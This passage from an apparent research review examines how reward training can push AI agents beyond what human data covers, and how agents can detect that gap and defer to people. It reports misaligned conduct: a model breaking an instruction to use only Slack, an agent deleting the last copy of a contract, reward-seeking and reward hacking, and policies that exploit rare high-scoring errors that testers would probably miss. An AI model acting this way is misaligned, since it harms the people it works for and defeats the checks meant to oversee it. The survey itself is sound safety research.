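Basing new evaluations on past incidents also has limits. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi warned that a developer who repeatedly patches the latest failure is "sitting on a time bomb". But OpenAI found that improvement on the new evaluations led to safer behavior in actual use. It also accepts that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behavior, so it favors limited releases that it can pause. Such releases work best when the first failure is small enough to recover from.

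### Forgetting and missing values

OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as runs got longer. After OpenAI trained the model specifically to remember them, it stayed aligned through longer runs. This is encouraging because it suggests that part of the problem is forgetting. A model that has forgotten an instruction may still follow it when reminded, and memory is probably easier to train and test than values.

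But OpenAI doesn't report how large the improvement was or how much of the misbehavior came from forgetting. The model that published its results may have forgotten the instruction to use only Slack, or remembered it and given more weight to the competition's rules. Developers could test this by repeating the instruction just before the critical step. If the model then complied, forgetting would be the likely cause.

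Menon and colleagues found that several models could identify the correct goal after taking over a run that had drifted from it, but still failed to pursue it fully. Ambiguous instructions caused some of these failures. GPT-5-mini had trouble following the goal completely until the researchers stated that the agent had to use the entire budget, including money already invested in stocks. Neither problem looks like simple forgetting. Sinha and colleagues found that removing a model's earlier answers from its history reduced the effect of past mistakes, which suggests that remembering everything isn't ideal. A good memory for long tasks would keep the instructions without leading the agent to imitate its own errors.

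Better memory helps most directly with rules that someone has stated. A commonsense default is unstated, so the history may contain no sentence for the agent to remember. Memory can still matter, because whether a default applies often depends on facts from much earlier in the task. An agent may know that it shouldn't delete the last copy of a contract, but to follow that default on Sunday evening, it has to remember that it deleted the other copy on Saturday morning.

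## Whether optimization moves agents away from what human data covers

The records agent was doing ordinary work quickly and lost track of an important fact. It had no particular incentive to delete the firm's last copy of a contract, but training for high reward could give agents an incentive to take actions that human data doesn't cover. This would happen if the highest-scoring options tend to fall outside that data. An agent that got better at finding high scores would then act more often where its commonsense defaults are least reliable.

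There is a sound argument that optimization can move agents away from what human data covers, though it depends on how the scorer treats unfamiliar options. The measurements on language models are harder to interpret. Some studies found that reward training mostly makes a model better at what it could already do, while others found that it produces solutions the model would practically never have reached before. Almost all of these studies count correct answers, but an agent can reach a state nobody has faced while giving only ordinary answers.

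### Selecting for errors

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its connection to the goal behind it. They call the most basic one regressional. An option's score is its true value plus an error, so the option with the highest score probably has both a high true value and a large error in its favor. It is therefore usually worth less than its score. Only an exact measure avoids this.

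If the scorer's errors are equally large for all options, the top-scoring option tends to fall short of its score but is still better than most. The problem gets worse when the scorer makes larger errors on options that human data doesn't cover, as one would expect of a scorer that learned from human judgments.

Consider an agent choosing among 2,000 plans, of which human data covers 1,000. The true values of both kinds average zero and have a spread (standard deviation) of 1. The scorer's errors have a spread of 1 on the covered plans and 5 on the uncovered ones. The highest of 1,000 random draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top covered plan scores about 3.24 × √(1 + 1) = 4.6, and the top uncovered plan about 3.24 × √(1 + 25) = 16.5. To estimate what each is really worth, we multiply its score by the share of the variation in scores that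 comes from true value:

expected true value = score × v² / (v² + e²)

Here v is the spread of true values and e is the spread of errors. The covered plan is worth about 2.3 and the uncovered plan about 0.6, but an optimizer that goes by the score picks the uncovered plan.

Searching over more plans makes the top-scoring one more likely to be one that human data doesn't cover. With one covered plan and one uncovered plan, the uncovered plan scores higher half the time, but with 1,000 of each, the top-scoring plan is almost always uncovered. A KL penalty doesn't distinguish between the two kinds. If the reference policy proposed all 2,000 plans with equal probability, always choosing the top-scoring one would give a KL divergence of 7.6 nats, whether or not human data covered it.

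Leaving the data isn't always a mistake, however. The table adds two cases in which the agent does better by leaving.

| Plans | Spread of true values | Spread of errors | Top score | Expected true value of the top plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 covered | 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 uncovered | 1 | 5 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 uncovered, with larger real differences | 5 | 5 | 22.9 | 11.5 |
| 1 million uncovered, scored as accurately as the covered ones | 1 | 1 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

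When uncovered plans differ more in value than covered ones, a high score is better evidence that an uncovered plan is good, and the agent is right to prefer it. Move 37 was probably a case like this. If the scorer is equally accurate on covered and uncovered plans but there are a thousand times as many uncovered ones, the agent picks an uncovered plan 99.9% of the time and benefits from doing so.

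Optimization favors plans that human data covers if the scorer lowers the scores of unfamiliar plans enough. Suppose that, to correct for scoring errors, it divided the scores of covered plans by 2 and those of uncovered plans by 26. The best covered plan would then score 2.3 and the best uncovered plan 0.6, so the agent would choose the covered one. A scorer that falls back on a constant for strange inputs might have this effect unintentionally, provided the constant is lower than the scores of good familiar plans. But scorers can also overrate unfamiliar plans, as the reward models did with unfamiliar answers, which makes an agent even more likely to choose plans outside the data.

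### When the proxy stops tracking the goal

Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal variety of Goodhart's law concerns proxies that track the goal well in ordinary conditions but not at extreme values. Suppose a company measures its support clerks by how many emails they answer. Among clerks who answer between 20 and 80 a day, those who answer more may well help more customers. But an agent could send 50,000 replies a day, and the clerks' records contain no evidence about whether those replies would help anyone.

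Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. Sometimes the relationship is the same everywhere but looks simpler in the observed range, like the curve that the ReLU networks continued as a straight line. In other cases the relationship itself changes at some point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so a reading near the maximum can go with far more damage than one would predict from earlier records.

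When an agent trained on human work scores very high, its behavior tends to fall outside the data. Any score above the best one in the human records is new on at least that measure. This is harmless if nothing else changes. For example, a program that sorts a list faster than any human-written program still produces a sorted list. An email agent rewarded for the number of replies it sends is more worrying. The clerks' default of reading a message before replying limited how many replies they sent, so the reward gives the agent a reason to drop that default.

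The other two varieties don't require extreme values. In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure without changing what it stands for, like a teacher who raises grades without teaching anything. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. An agent under strong reward pressure could run into all four at once.

### Values for actions that nobody has tried

Reward training usually gives an agent a chance to correct its overestimates, since it tries the action and receives the actual reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from stored records of what others did. Suppose it learns to run the chemical plant from old logs. A common method estimates the value of each valve setting like this:

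value of a setting = reward now + highest estimated value among the next settings

Taking the highest estimate again selects for errors. Suppose ten untried next settings are all truly worth zero, and the estimates have errors with a spread of 1. The highest estimate will average about 1.5. That excess becomes part of the estimate for the step before, where taking the highest estimate adds a similar excess. If the errors are independent and later rewards count in full, a worthless 20-step schedule looks worth about 31 points. The agent never tries the schedule during training, so nothing corrects the estimate.

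*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) points out that many methods that learn from data collected by another policy use KL constraints to avoid relying on poor value estimates. The constraint keeps the agent near the policy that collected the data, where its estimates are more reliable. Language models trained with rewards usually learn from feedback on their own current outputs. But if that feedback comes from a learned reward model, it can be wrong about unfamiliar outputs in much the same way.

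### Rare but enormous errors

The example of the 2,000 plans is fairly mild because its errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large ones almost impossible. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows, so a single extreme case can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any average reward, however high, with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

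The new policy behaves normally almost always and very rarely produces an output with an enormous score. Suppose the chance that a reference output scores above x is 1/x², so that one in 100 million outputs scores above 10,000. A policy that produces such scores once in a thousand outputs, and otherwise copies the reference policy, raises its average score by about 20 points with a divergence of only 0.01 nats. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.14 points. A policy that instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 outputs gains the same 20 points with a divergence of 0.00015 nats. People who tested this policy on a thousand samples would probably see nothing wrong, since there is only about a 1% chance that the samples would include one of those outputs.

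Extra reward is useful only if it comes from true value rather than error. Kwa and colleagues assume that the reward is the true value plus an independent error. If both are light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, true value keeps rising as the KL penalty weakens. But suppose an agent accepts only outputs whose reward exceeds some threshold. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, then as the threshold rises, the accepted outputs end up no better on average than outputs chosen at random.

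The researchers then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked light-tailed in most tests, although one result for the larger model was ambiguous. They also searched for texts that the larger model would score too highly. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13 nats, and this would raise the average score by only about 0.02 points.

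That is reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice, and they expect that future sources of reward could be heavy-tailed. RLVR typically gives a reward of 0 or 1, and a reward with fixed limits has no heavy tail. Profit has no such limit, so for an agent running a business like the simulated vending machine, one successful exploit could be worth more than years of honest trading.

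### Evidence that training stays close to the base model

These arguments describe what an optimizer would do if it could find the highest-scoring options. Reward training reinforces only what the model produces, so researchers have measured whether training leads the model to produce anything new. Most use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A high pass@1 means the model is usually right, and pass@k for a large k shows how many of the problems it can solve at all.

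Training can raise a model's pass@1, the chance that it solves a problem in one attempt, while lowering its pass@128, the chance that it solves the problem at least once in 128 attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 50% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it always solves A and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 26% to 50%, while its average pass@128 falls from about 96% to 50%.

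Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models trained with RLVR did better than their base models with few attempts, but worse with many. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the solutions to 25 of the hardest problems in an easier set, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already within the base model's reach.

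Wu and colleagues counted the correct solutions that models gained and lost through reward training, allowing up to 16,384 attempts per problem. One 1.5-billion-parameter model with unusually long reward training kept 2,388 of the correct solutions its base model could reach, lost 175 and gained 48. In most of the gains, the base model either already produced the pieces of a solution but seldom put them together, or gave the right answer in the wrong format.

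Another comparison used copies of one model trained on the same problems, either by imitating worked solutions or by reward. On a set of 272 problems, imitation gained 28 solutions and lost 18, while reward training gained 12 and lost 34. So the narrowing seems to come from how reward training works, not just from the choice of problems.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do arithmetic with relabelled numbers. Some copies learned to work forward from the start, some backward from the result, and some both ways. After reward training on longer problems, copies that knew only one method levelled off at about 60% correct (forward) and 50% (backward). Copies that knew both learned which to use for which problem and got at least 95% right. The researchers never saw reward training produce a new method.

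If these findings held generally, reward training would seldom lead an agent to produce outputs outside its base model's effective support. This might offer real protection against plans that a base model produces at most once in a million attempts.

### Evidence that it can leave

The protection fails when training gives the model a way to reach new behavior. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapted a puzzle game about sorting robots into a programming language that no model could have seen before. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, solved none in 128 attempts per puzzle. Ordinary RLVR made no progress because it had no successful attempts to reinforce.

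Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. Training with this reward alone also stalled, but the model began to produce an occasional complete solution. They switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, and for about 450 training steps the model still succeeded less than 1% of the time. Then its success rate rose suddenly, and it eventually solved the whole family. In separate tasks on simulating bouncing balls, trained models could handle harder versions and new combinations of what they had learned, but did badly on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

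Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, suggest why the results differ. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations. None of the reward training they tried raised pass@128 on problems of that length, because the models could already solve nearly all of them given enough attempts. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, improved pass@128 both on those and on problems with 15 to 20, where the base model had almost no success, with gains of up to 42 percentage points. They call the 11-to-14 range the "edge of competence" and find that training on problems well beyond it helps much less.

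On this account, the studies that found no expansion used standard mathematics and coding problems, which pretraining covers well. The account also implies that training moves the edge, so a problem that is out of reach today may be at the edge after another round. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing new problems accordingly. A developer who keeps doing this could take a model a long way from its base through a series of small steps.

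In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, one rule at a time. For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a". Then they rewarded the model for reducing long strings to a target letter within 256 tokens. The hardest strings needed more single-rule steps than would fit in that limit, and the base model solved none of them in 1,024 attempts each. After reward training, the model solved some of them within 16 attempts.

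The model did this by merging steps. With the two rules above, it could go from "bae" to "a" directly, which no training example had shown. It first got better at the single rules, then started to combine them, and later reused the combinations that worked. This happened only if the base model was already used to applying several reductions in a row. Seeing the same number of reductions scattered among other moves wasn't enough.

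Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment by training Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. At four difficulty levels where single steps wouldn't fit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts, while the model before training rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. Every success used a valid merged step. In 7 of 9 circuits, the model also correctly applied a kind of merged step that training had never required.

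This is close to the composition described in the last section, since familiar steps combine into something that isn't in the data. The merged steps stayed valid in these experiments because an invalid one usually led to a wrong answer and lost the reward. But skipping a commonsense precaution often doesn't lower the reward. Suppose an agent learns to look for a second copy of a file before deleting the first. If it merged the two steps into a plain deletion, it would finish sooner, and a reward for free disk space would be the same even if no second copy existed.

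Both groups of findings can be right about the tasks they tested, but neither is a good guide to the largest systems. Most of the models studied have between 100 million and 14 billion parameters, and the clearest cases of going beyond what human data covers come from puzzles that researchers designed to be learnable. OpenAI's long-horizon model has since disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, so current systems can produce results that no person had found. It isn't clear how much of that result came from reward training and how much from pretraining or long search, but the result makes it unwise to rely on an agent staying within what its base model could easily have produced.

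### Habits that training makes rare

An agent can also lose commonsense defaults without leaving its base model's support, because training may make the cautious options too rare to matter. Abdulsalam and colleagues analyze this for GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem. If attempts simply succeed or fail, the algorithm pushes the frequency of any habit up or down in proportion to

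share of successful attempts that show the habit − share of failed attempts that show it

Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at a task with a time limit, and 4 succeed. Waiting for an answer uses up time, so the agent stops to ask the user a question in only 1 of the 4 successes (25%) but in 6 of the 12 failures (50%). Training therefore makes asking rarer, although asking isn't part of the reward. If asking had helped the agent succeed, training would have made it more common.

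*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the same effect with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates a trait's spread to its covariance with reproductive success. In a toy policy, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, and the researchers varied how strongly another trait correlated with quality. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. If no available action showed the trait, training couldn't change it. However, the toy policy stored each action separately. In a language model, one update affects many situations, so a default could also weaken because training discouraged similar behavior in other situations.

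The mathematical analysis in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) indicates that RLVR can discourage correct strategies that are difficult and specific to one field, in favor of easier, more widely useful ones. Many rules of conduct are similarly specific. For example, a rule that certain records must stay untouched during a lawsuit rarely applies, whereas "delete what nobody has opened recently" nearly always works.

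*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured such losses between two ordinary goals: solving mathematics problems and following instructions about the form of an answer. Reward training on mathematics raised Qwen3-8B's success rate at following instructions on a typical attempt by 6.5 percentage points. But the share of prompts on which it succeeded at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. After training, the model always succeeded or always failed on more of the prompts.

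Training on instructions had a clearer downside. The model increasingly opened its mathematics answers with a result instead of working step by step, and it found fewer correct answers at every reported number of attempts above one. Its answers changed most in the first token. When Wei and colleagues changed the openings, the model's chance of finding a solution also changed, so the openings were at least one cause of the decline.

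Training mostly just reordered continuations that were already likely. Where the trained and base models differed most, the trained model's top choice was among the base model's top three at least 89% of the time. The opening of a mathematics answer was an exception. After training on instructions, the most likely first token was one that the study's two base models had given average probabilities of only 1.9% and 0.4%, and the rest of the answer followed from that opening. Something similar could happen with an agent's actions if training led it to start by deleting a folder instead of checking who owns it.

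These losses also affect what developers can teach later. Reward training needs some attempts that succeed and some that fail. When Wei and colleagues trained on instructions and then on mathematics, the share of mathematics prompts with mixed results fell from 33.6% to 1.6% within 20 steps, which left little to learn from. A developer who trains an agent to finish tasks before rewarding it for caution could find that it no longer shows enough caution to reward. A KL penalty helped only partly, since the setting that best preserved mathematics also gave the smallest improvement on instructions. Wei and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the exact figures may not be stable. Demonstrations of cautious behavior should avoid the problem, because imitation doesn't require the model to produce the behavior first.

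### Familiar outputs and unfamiliar states

The studies of RLVR examine whether a model's answers are new. For an agent's conduct, it often matters more whether the resulting situation is new, and familiar actions can produce a new situation. An agent that reads one mailbox after another is repeating an ordinary command, but after a thousand mailboxes it may know more about the company's private business than any employee ever has.

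This barely shows up in support or KL divergence. Suppose that after each mailbox, the reference policy has a 99.9% chance of going on to the next one and otherwise stops to ask. It will read a thousand mailboxes in a row 37% of the time, so the sequence is well within its effective support. A trained agent that never stops has a KL divergence of only 1 nat from the reference policy over all thousand mailboxes. By the standards of Yue and colleagues or Wu and colleagues, reward training would have added nothing new, since the base model could already produce this sequence.

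A new method can also produce an ordinary result. For example, a program may sort a list in a way nobody has thought of, and the output is still an ordinary sorted list. It would be correct to count that program as a departure from the base model, but the departure is little evidence of whether any commonsense default was at risk.

Laidlaw and others, cited by Kwa and colleagues, propose penalizing an agent for visiting different states from the reference policy instead of for taking different actions. This is closer to what matters, because it could catch a small change in behavior that leads to very different states. But Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed rewards can defeat this penalty too. It also compares the agent with a model, not with people, so an agent that read a thousand mailboxes wouldn't be penalized for it if the reference policy would do the same with the same access.

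The studies leave open whether reward training makes agents more likely to end up in states that human data doesn't cover. One reason to expect this is that many rewards grow with the amount of work done, while human data covers only as much work as people can do. If each mailbox adds a little to the chance of finding fraud, an agent rewarded for finding fraud has as much reason to read the thousandth as the first. Researchers could test this by placing an agent and its reference policy in the same simulated company and comparing the states they reach with those in real employees' records. They would have to group states by what matters for conduct, which takes the same judgment as deciding which states count as covered.

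### Varied training and strategies that work everywhere

Training agents in more kinds of environment can leave fewer situations uncovered. Singh and colleagues' experiment with broken assumptions supports this: agents that practiced on altered tasks coped better with new ones. But variety may also affect which strategies training selects.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reward training. *Physics of RL*, a blog post based on a toy model, offers the hypothesis that one such pressure comes from more varied training, which makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. An agent that works out what the grader will score and then does that can use the same approach in a coding task, a customer complaint or a game.

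As a simplified example, suppose a model needs 100 training episodes in an environment to learn the skill that succeeds there. Reward-seeking starts out much rarer and needs 20,000 episodes to take hold, but those can come from any environment. With 10 environments, the model learns every local skill after 1,000 episodes and then earns full reward everywhere, so training no longer favors reward-seeking. With 1,000 environments, learning every local skill would take 100,000 episodes, and reward-seeking takes hold long before that.

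In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start at a very low probability and still become dominant if the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes. Similarly, the reward-seeking twins in Cohen and colleagues' theorem have very little weight until reward training amplifies them. Varied training might be one way to reach such a policy in practice, because it would reinforce the same general habit thousands of times and wouldn't have to find a complete plan by chance.

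The argument requires that an update in one environment strengthens reward-seeking in the others. One reader of *Physics of RL* said that reward-seeking wins if it transfers better than the local skills can be learned. Another pointed out that arithmetic probably transfers well too and isn't reward-seeking. The same could be true of checking one's work or asking about unclear instructions, as long as the training environments reward these habits often enough.

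Apollo Research tested the framework on several training pipelines, but it describes which traits spread in training, not what those traits lead to in a situation nobody has faced. In such a situation, an agent that had learned to check and ask would probably still do so. A reward-seeking agent would look for whatever a grader might score, which in the company's mailboxes could be the number of frauds it finds. Adding training environments would expose both agents to more situations, so developers need to know which general habit the added variety reinforces as well as how much it covers.

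## Recognizing an uncovered situation and holding back

An agent can't ask about everything, so asking is useful only if the agent can tell when it needs help. In a situation that human data doesn't cover, it first has to notice the gap. Then it needs either someone with a better answer or something safe to do in the meantime. Researchers have proved that idealized learners can do this. Tests of real agents are less encouraging, partly because a network may not detect a gap that matters to people.

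### Acting only where plausible hypotheses agree

Like the ordinary Bayesian imitator, the pessimistic imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed in 2022 starts with weighted hypotheses about what a person would do, but it doesn't average them. It ranks them by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that the action has under any hypothesis it kept. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator defers to the person, who chooses the action.

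Suppose an email agent has three hypotheses about whether a clerk with access to every mailbox would open the next one, and α is 0.2.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Weight needed to stay | Opens the mailbox | Skips it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The third hypothesis drops out. The agent opens the mailbox with probability 0.2, skips it with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.7. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average all three hypotheses and open the mailbox 70% of the time. If the person skips the mailbox the first two times the agent asks, the first hypothesis drops out too, and the agent stops asking. The weights change only when the person chooses an action, which blocks the feedback that let the reward-seeking twins gain weight from the agent's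 own behavior.

As long as the correct hypothesis stays in the set, the agent never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Asking adds only the person's own choices, so an agent that asks with probability θ takes any action at most 1 + θ times as often as the person. If θ is 1% at each of 1,000 steps, these factors multiply to about 21,000, so a disaster that the person would cause once in a billion runs would happen at most about once in 48,000. The agent would still never do anything the person would never do. Cohen and colleagues prove a bound that allows θ to vary, but this bound falls very slowly as the event becomes rarer. The probability that the correct hypothesis stays in the set throughout is at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is 0.1 and α is 0.001, that probability is at least 99%.

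Requests for help become rare. If we cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the cubes over an unlimited future, the expected total is finite. An agent could meet this condition by asking with a probability of 1 divided by the square root of the step number. It would make about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and then about one per thousand steps. The proven limit on the total is about 500 billion for two actions and the values of w and α above, which is far too high to be useful in practice. An imitator with half a million hypotheses did much better in a simulation, where it recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency who would leave if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

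The simulation met the proof's main assumption, that one of the hypotheses describes the person exactly. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic. Somebody also has to choose α without knowing w, and the world has to respond to an action the same way whether the agent or the person takes it.

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues showed that if this imitator is the reference policy for reward training, limiting an agent's KL divergence from it also limits the agent's divergence from the person, because the first is at least as large as the second. The ordinary imitator does not guarantee this. But the agent must be free to ask instead of acting. In the mailbox example, the probabilities of the two actions sum to only 0.3, so a policy that never asked would have a divergence of at least 1.2 nats at that step. Nobody has yet found a practical way to approximate the imitator that can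 ask in a large language model.

### Avoiding events that have never happened

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply similar caution to an agent that seeks reward. At each step, the agent gathers its most probable hypotheses about how the world works until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, β. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case reward under those hypotheses. It tends to hand the decision to a mentor, who may be a person, when the mentor seems likely to earn much more than that worst case, and it always does so when every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

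With β close enough to 1, this agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even if nobody has told it which events to avoid. The proof relies on twins like those that undermined the ordinary imitator. Suppose the event is the deletion of a firm's last backup. The correct model of the world has a twin that makes the same predictions until the deletion and then predicts zero reward forever. Evidence can't rule the twin out before then, so with a high enough β the agent always takes it into account, and any action that deletes the last backup has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent therefore does something else or defers to the mentor.

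β may need to be very close to 100%. If the correct model starts with 10% of the weight and the twin with a thousandth of that, β must be at least 99.9999% to guarantee a failure rate below 1%. The protection also ends once the event has happened. For example, if the mentor reads a thousand mailboxes even once, the agent has a precedent for doing the same.

An agent that avoided every new event could never act, since every moment is new under some description. A fixed β prevents this by leaving out the twins with the least weight. If simpler models start with more weight, those are the twins whose events take longest to describe. The agent's caution then depends on how simple an event is to describe, which may have little to do with how much it matters. For example, the agent might avoid "the first blue vase" because the description is short, yet allow a subtle breach of privacy that takes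 longer to describe.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as its mentor, and that its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. They don't show how long either takes, and the general version of the agent requires too much computation for any computer to run.

### A reward as evidence about familiar situations

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, begin with the person who writes the reward. Designers usually have certain situations in mind and choose a reward that leads to good behavior there. The reward is therefore good evidence about what they want in those situations and poor evidence about others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this as a probability:

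P(proxy reward | true reward) ∝ exp(k × average true reward of the behavior that the proxy produces in the designer's situations)

Here k is higher for a designer who is better at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns the proxy reward into a range of possible true rewards.

In their example, Alice designs a reward for a robot that she expects to drive over grass and dirt, and the robot comes across lava. The true value of crossing a square of lava might be −10, 0 or +10 points. Alice's reward would have produced the same behavior on grass and dirt in all three cases, so it gives no evidence about which value is right. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step and can take either 6 steps, two of them across lava, or 10 steps around it. If lava is worth 0, the short route is better, at −6 points against −10. But if lava is worth −10, the short route scores −26, so a robot that plans for the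 worst case goes around.

In simulations, robots using this method avoided lava much better than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had only raw measurements of the terrain and no lava detector. All the robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target, because it could mistake lava for the target. When a system sorts something unfamiliar into a familiar category, it loses most of the evidence that it should be cautious.

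Planning for the worst case also requires a baseline to compare plans with. When a robot is unsure, it will tend to fall back on that baseline, which could be staying put or its usual behavior in training. Usual behavior worked best as the baseline in these tests, perhaps because the new maps resembled the old ones. For the email agent, though, the usual behavior might be to open the next message.

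The method would suit an agent rewarded for finding fraud. If its designers were thinking only of audits of a few accounts, the reward is weak evidence that they want it to read every mailbox. But the agent needs a description of the situations the designers considered, and its set of possible rewards must include something close to the true one, because a reward outside that set can't make it hesitate.

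### Noticing what has changed

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* proposes training agents to detect unfamiliar situations and then ask for help or do something safe. Detection can be difficult. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) describes agents that learned to collect a coin at the far right of every level in the video game CoinRun. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents ignored it and still ran to the right, because getting the coin and going to the right-hand wall had required the same actions during training.

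In later experiments that Plaut reports, the agent could hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level. Several established methods for detecting unusual inputs did no better than asking for help at random. One of them used an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks. An ensemble is a natural stand-in for the pessimistic imitator's set of hypotheses, but networks all trained on levels with the coin on the right may well agree on the wrong goal. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on ensembles where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant hypotheses. Plaut suggests that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than novelty detection researchers usually study.

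The two best methods were simple. One asked for help when no action had a high probability, and the other asked with a small fixed probability at every step. An agent that asks at each step with 1% probability will ask at least once in 40% of 50-step levels and in 99% of 500-step levels. It is therefore most likely to ask in levels where it has missed the coin and is still playing. Asking at random works here because going to the wall does no harm, but it would be useless for an agent whose first mistake was to delete the only copy of a file.

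Plaut and coauthors have also proved that an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent. The agent asks when its current state is too far from any it has seen. A second result covers agents that have no mentor but can choose a safe fallback worth 0 points. It assumes rewards change gradually with distance from familiar states. For example, if acting in a familiar state earns 1 point, and the reward can change by at most 2 points per unit of distance, acting half a unit away earns at least 0 points, but acting three units away could lose 5. The agent can therefore explore near familiar states and avoid distant ones.

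Both proofs require the agent to measure distance correctly. On camera, the vase with the virus sample might be almost no distance from an ordinary vase, although breaking it would be far worse. Plaut answers that a suitable way of describing states would put such cases far apart, and that an agent may be able to sense unfamiliarity without having that description explicitly. It isn't clear that current detectors do this. If they rely on features a network learned in training, they are most likely to miss differences that didn't matter during training.

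### Language models that stop or ask

A language model has learned far more distinctions than a CoinRun agent, so it might notice more gaps. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested whether telling models they could quit would make them safer. They gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with harmless but incomplete instructions. In one task, a user wanted to send all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. An agent that was allowed to quit noticed the problem but sent the money to the first address anyway. When instructed to quit whenever it lacked the information to act safely, it stopped and asked which address to use.

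These detailed instructions raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the bare permission raised it by 0.17. Average helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2. Llama 3.1 8B never quit. Helpfulness would probably fall more in ordinary work, because the tasks were designed to contain a hazard and most models were not very helpful on them to begin with. Plaut, who took part in the study, also points out that it did not test a general instruction to be careful, so the option to quit may not explain the whole gain.

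*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores the questions that agents ask. Each task has a list of obstacles that the agent can resolve by asking a simulated person. The score combines precision, the share of questions that are relevant, with recall, the share of obstacles they resolve:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a task has four obstacles, an agent that resolves all of them by asking 10 questions, 4 of them relevant, scores 0.57. An agent that asks one good question and stops scores 0.40. This scoring discourages both constant questions and silence. But the simulated person replies "irrelevant question" to anything that doesn't match the list of obstacles. An agent would therefore lose points for raising a concern that the test's designers had overlooked, even though that could be the most valuable question in an uncovered situation.

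An agent also has to decide when it is unsure enough to ask a person. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), the agent weighs the cost of a mistake against the cost of a person's time. If a mistake costs $500 and a review costs $10, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 2%. Overconfident models in the study acted when they should have asked, and underconfident ones escalated decisions they could have handled. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B, given no threshold, usually declined to answer only when its confidence was below about 39%. That threshold makes sense if the harm from a wrong answer is less than two thirds of the benefit from a right one, but it would be reckless for irreversible actions.

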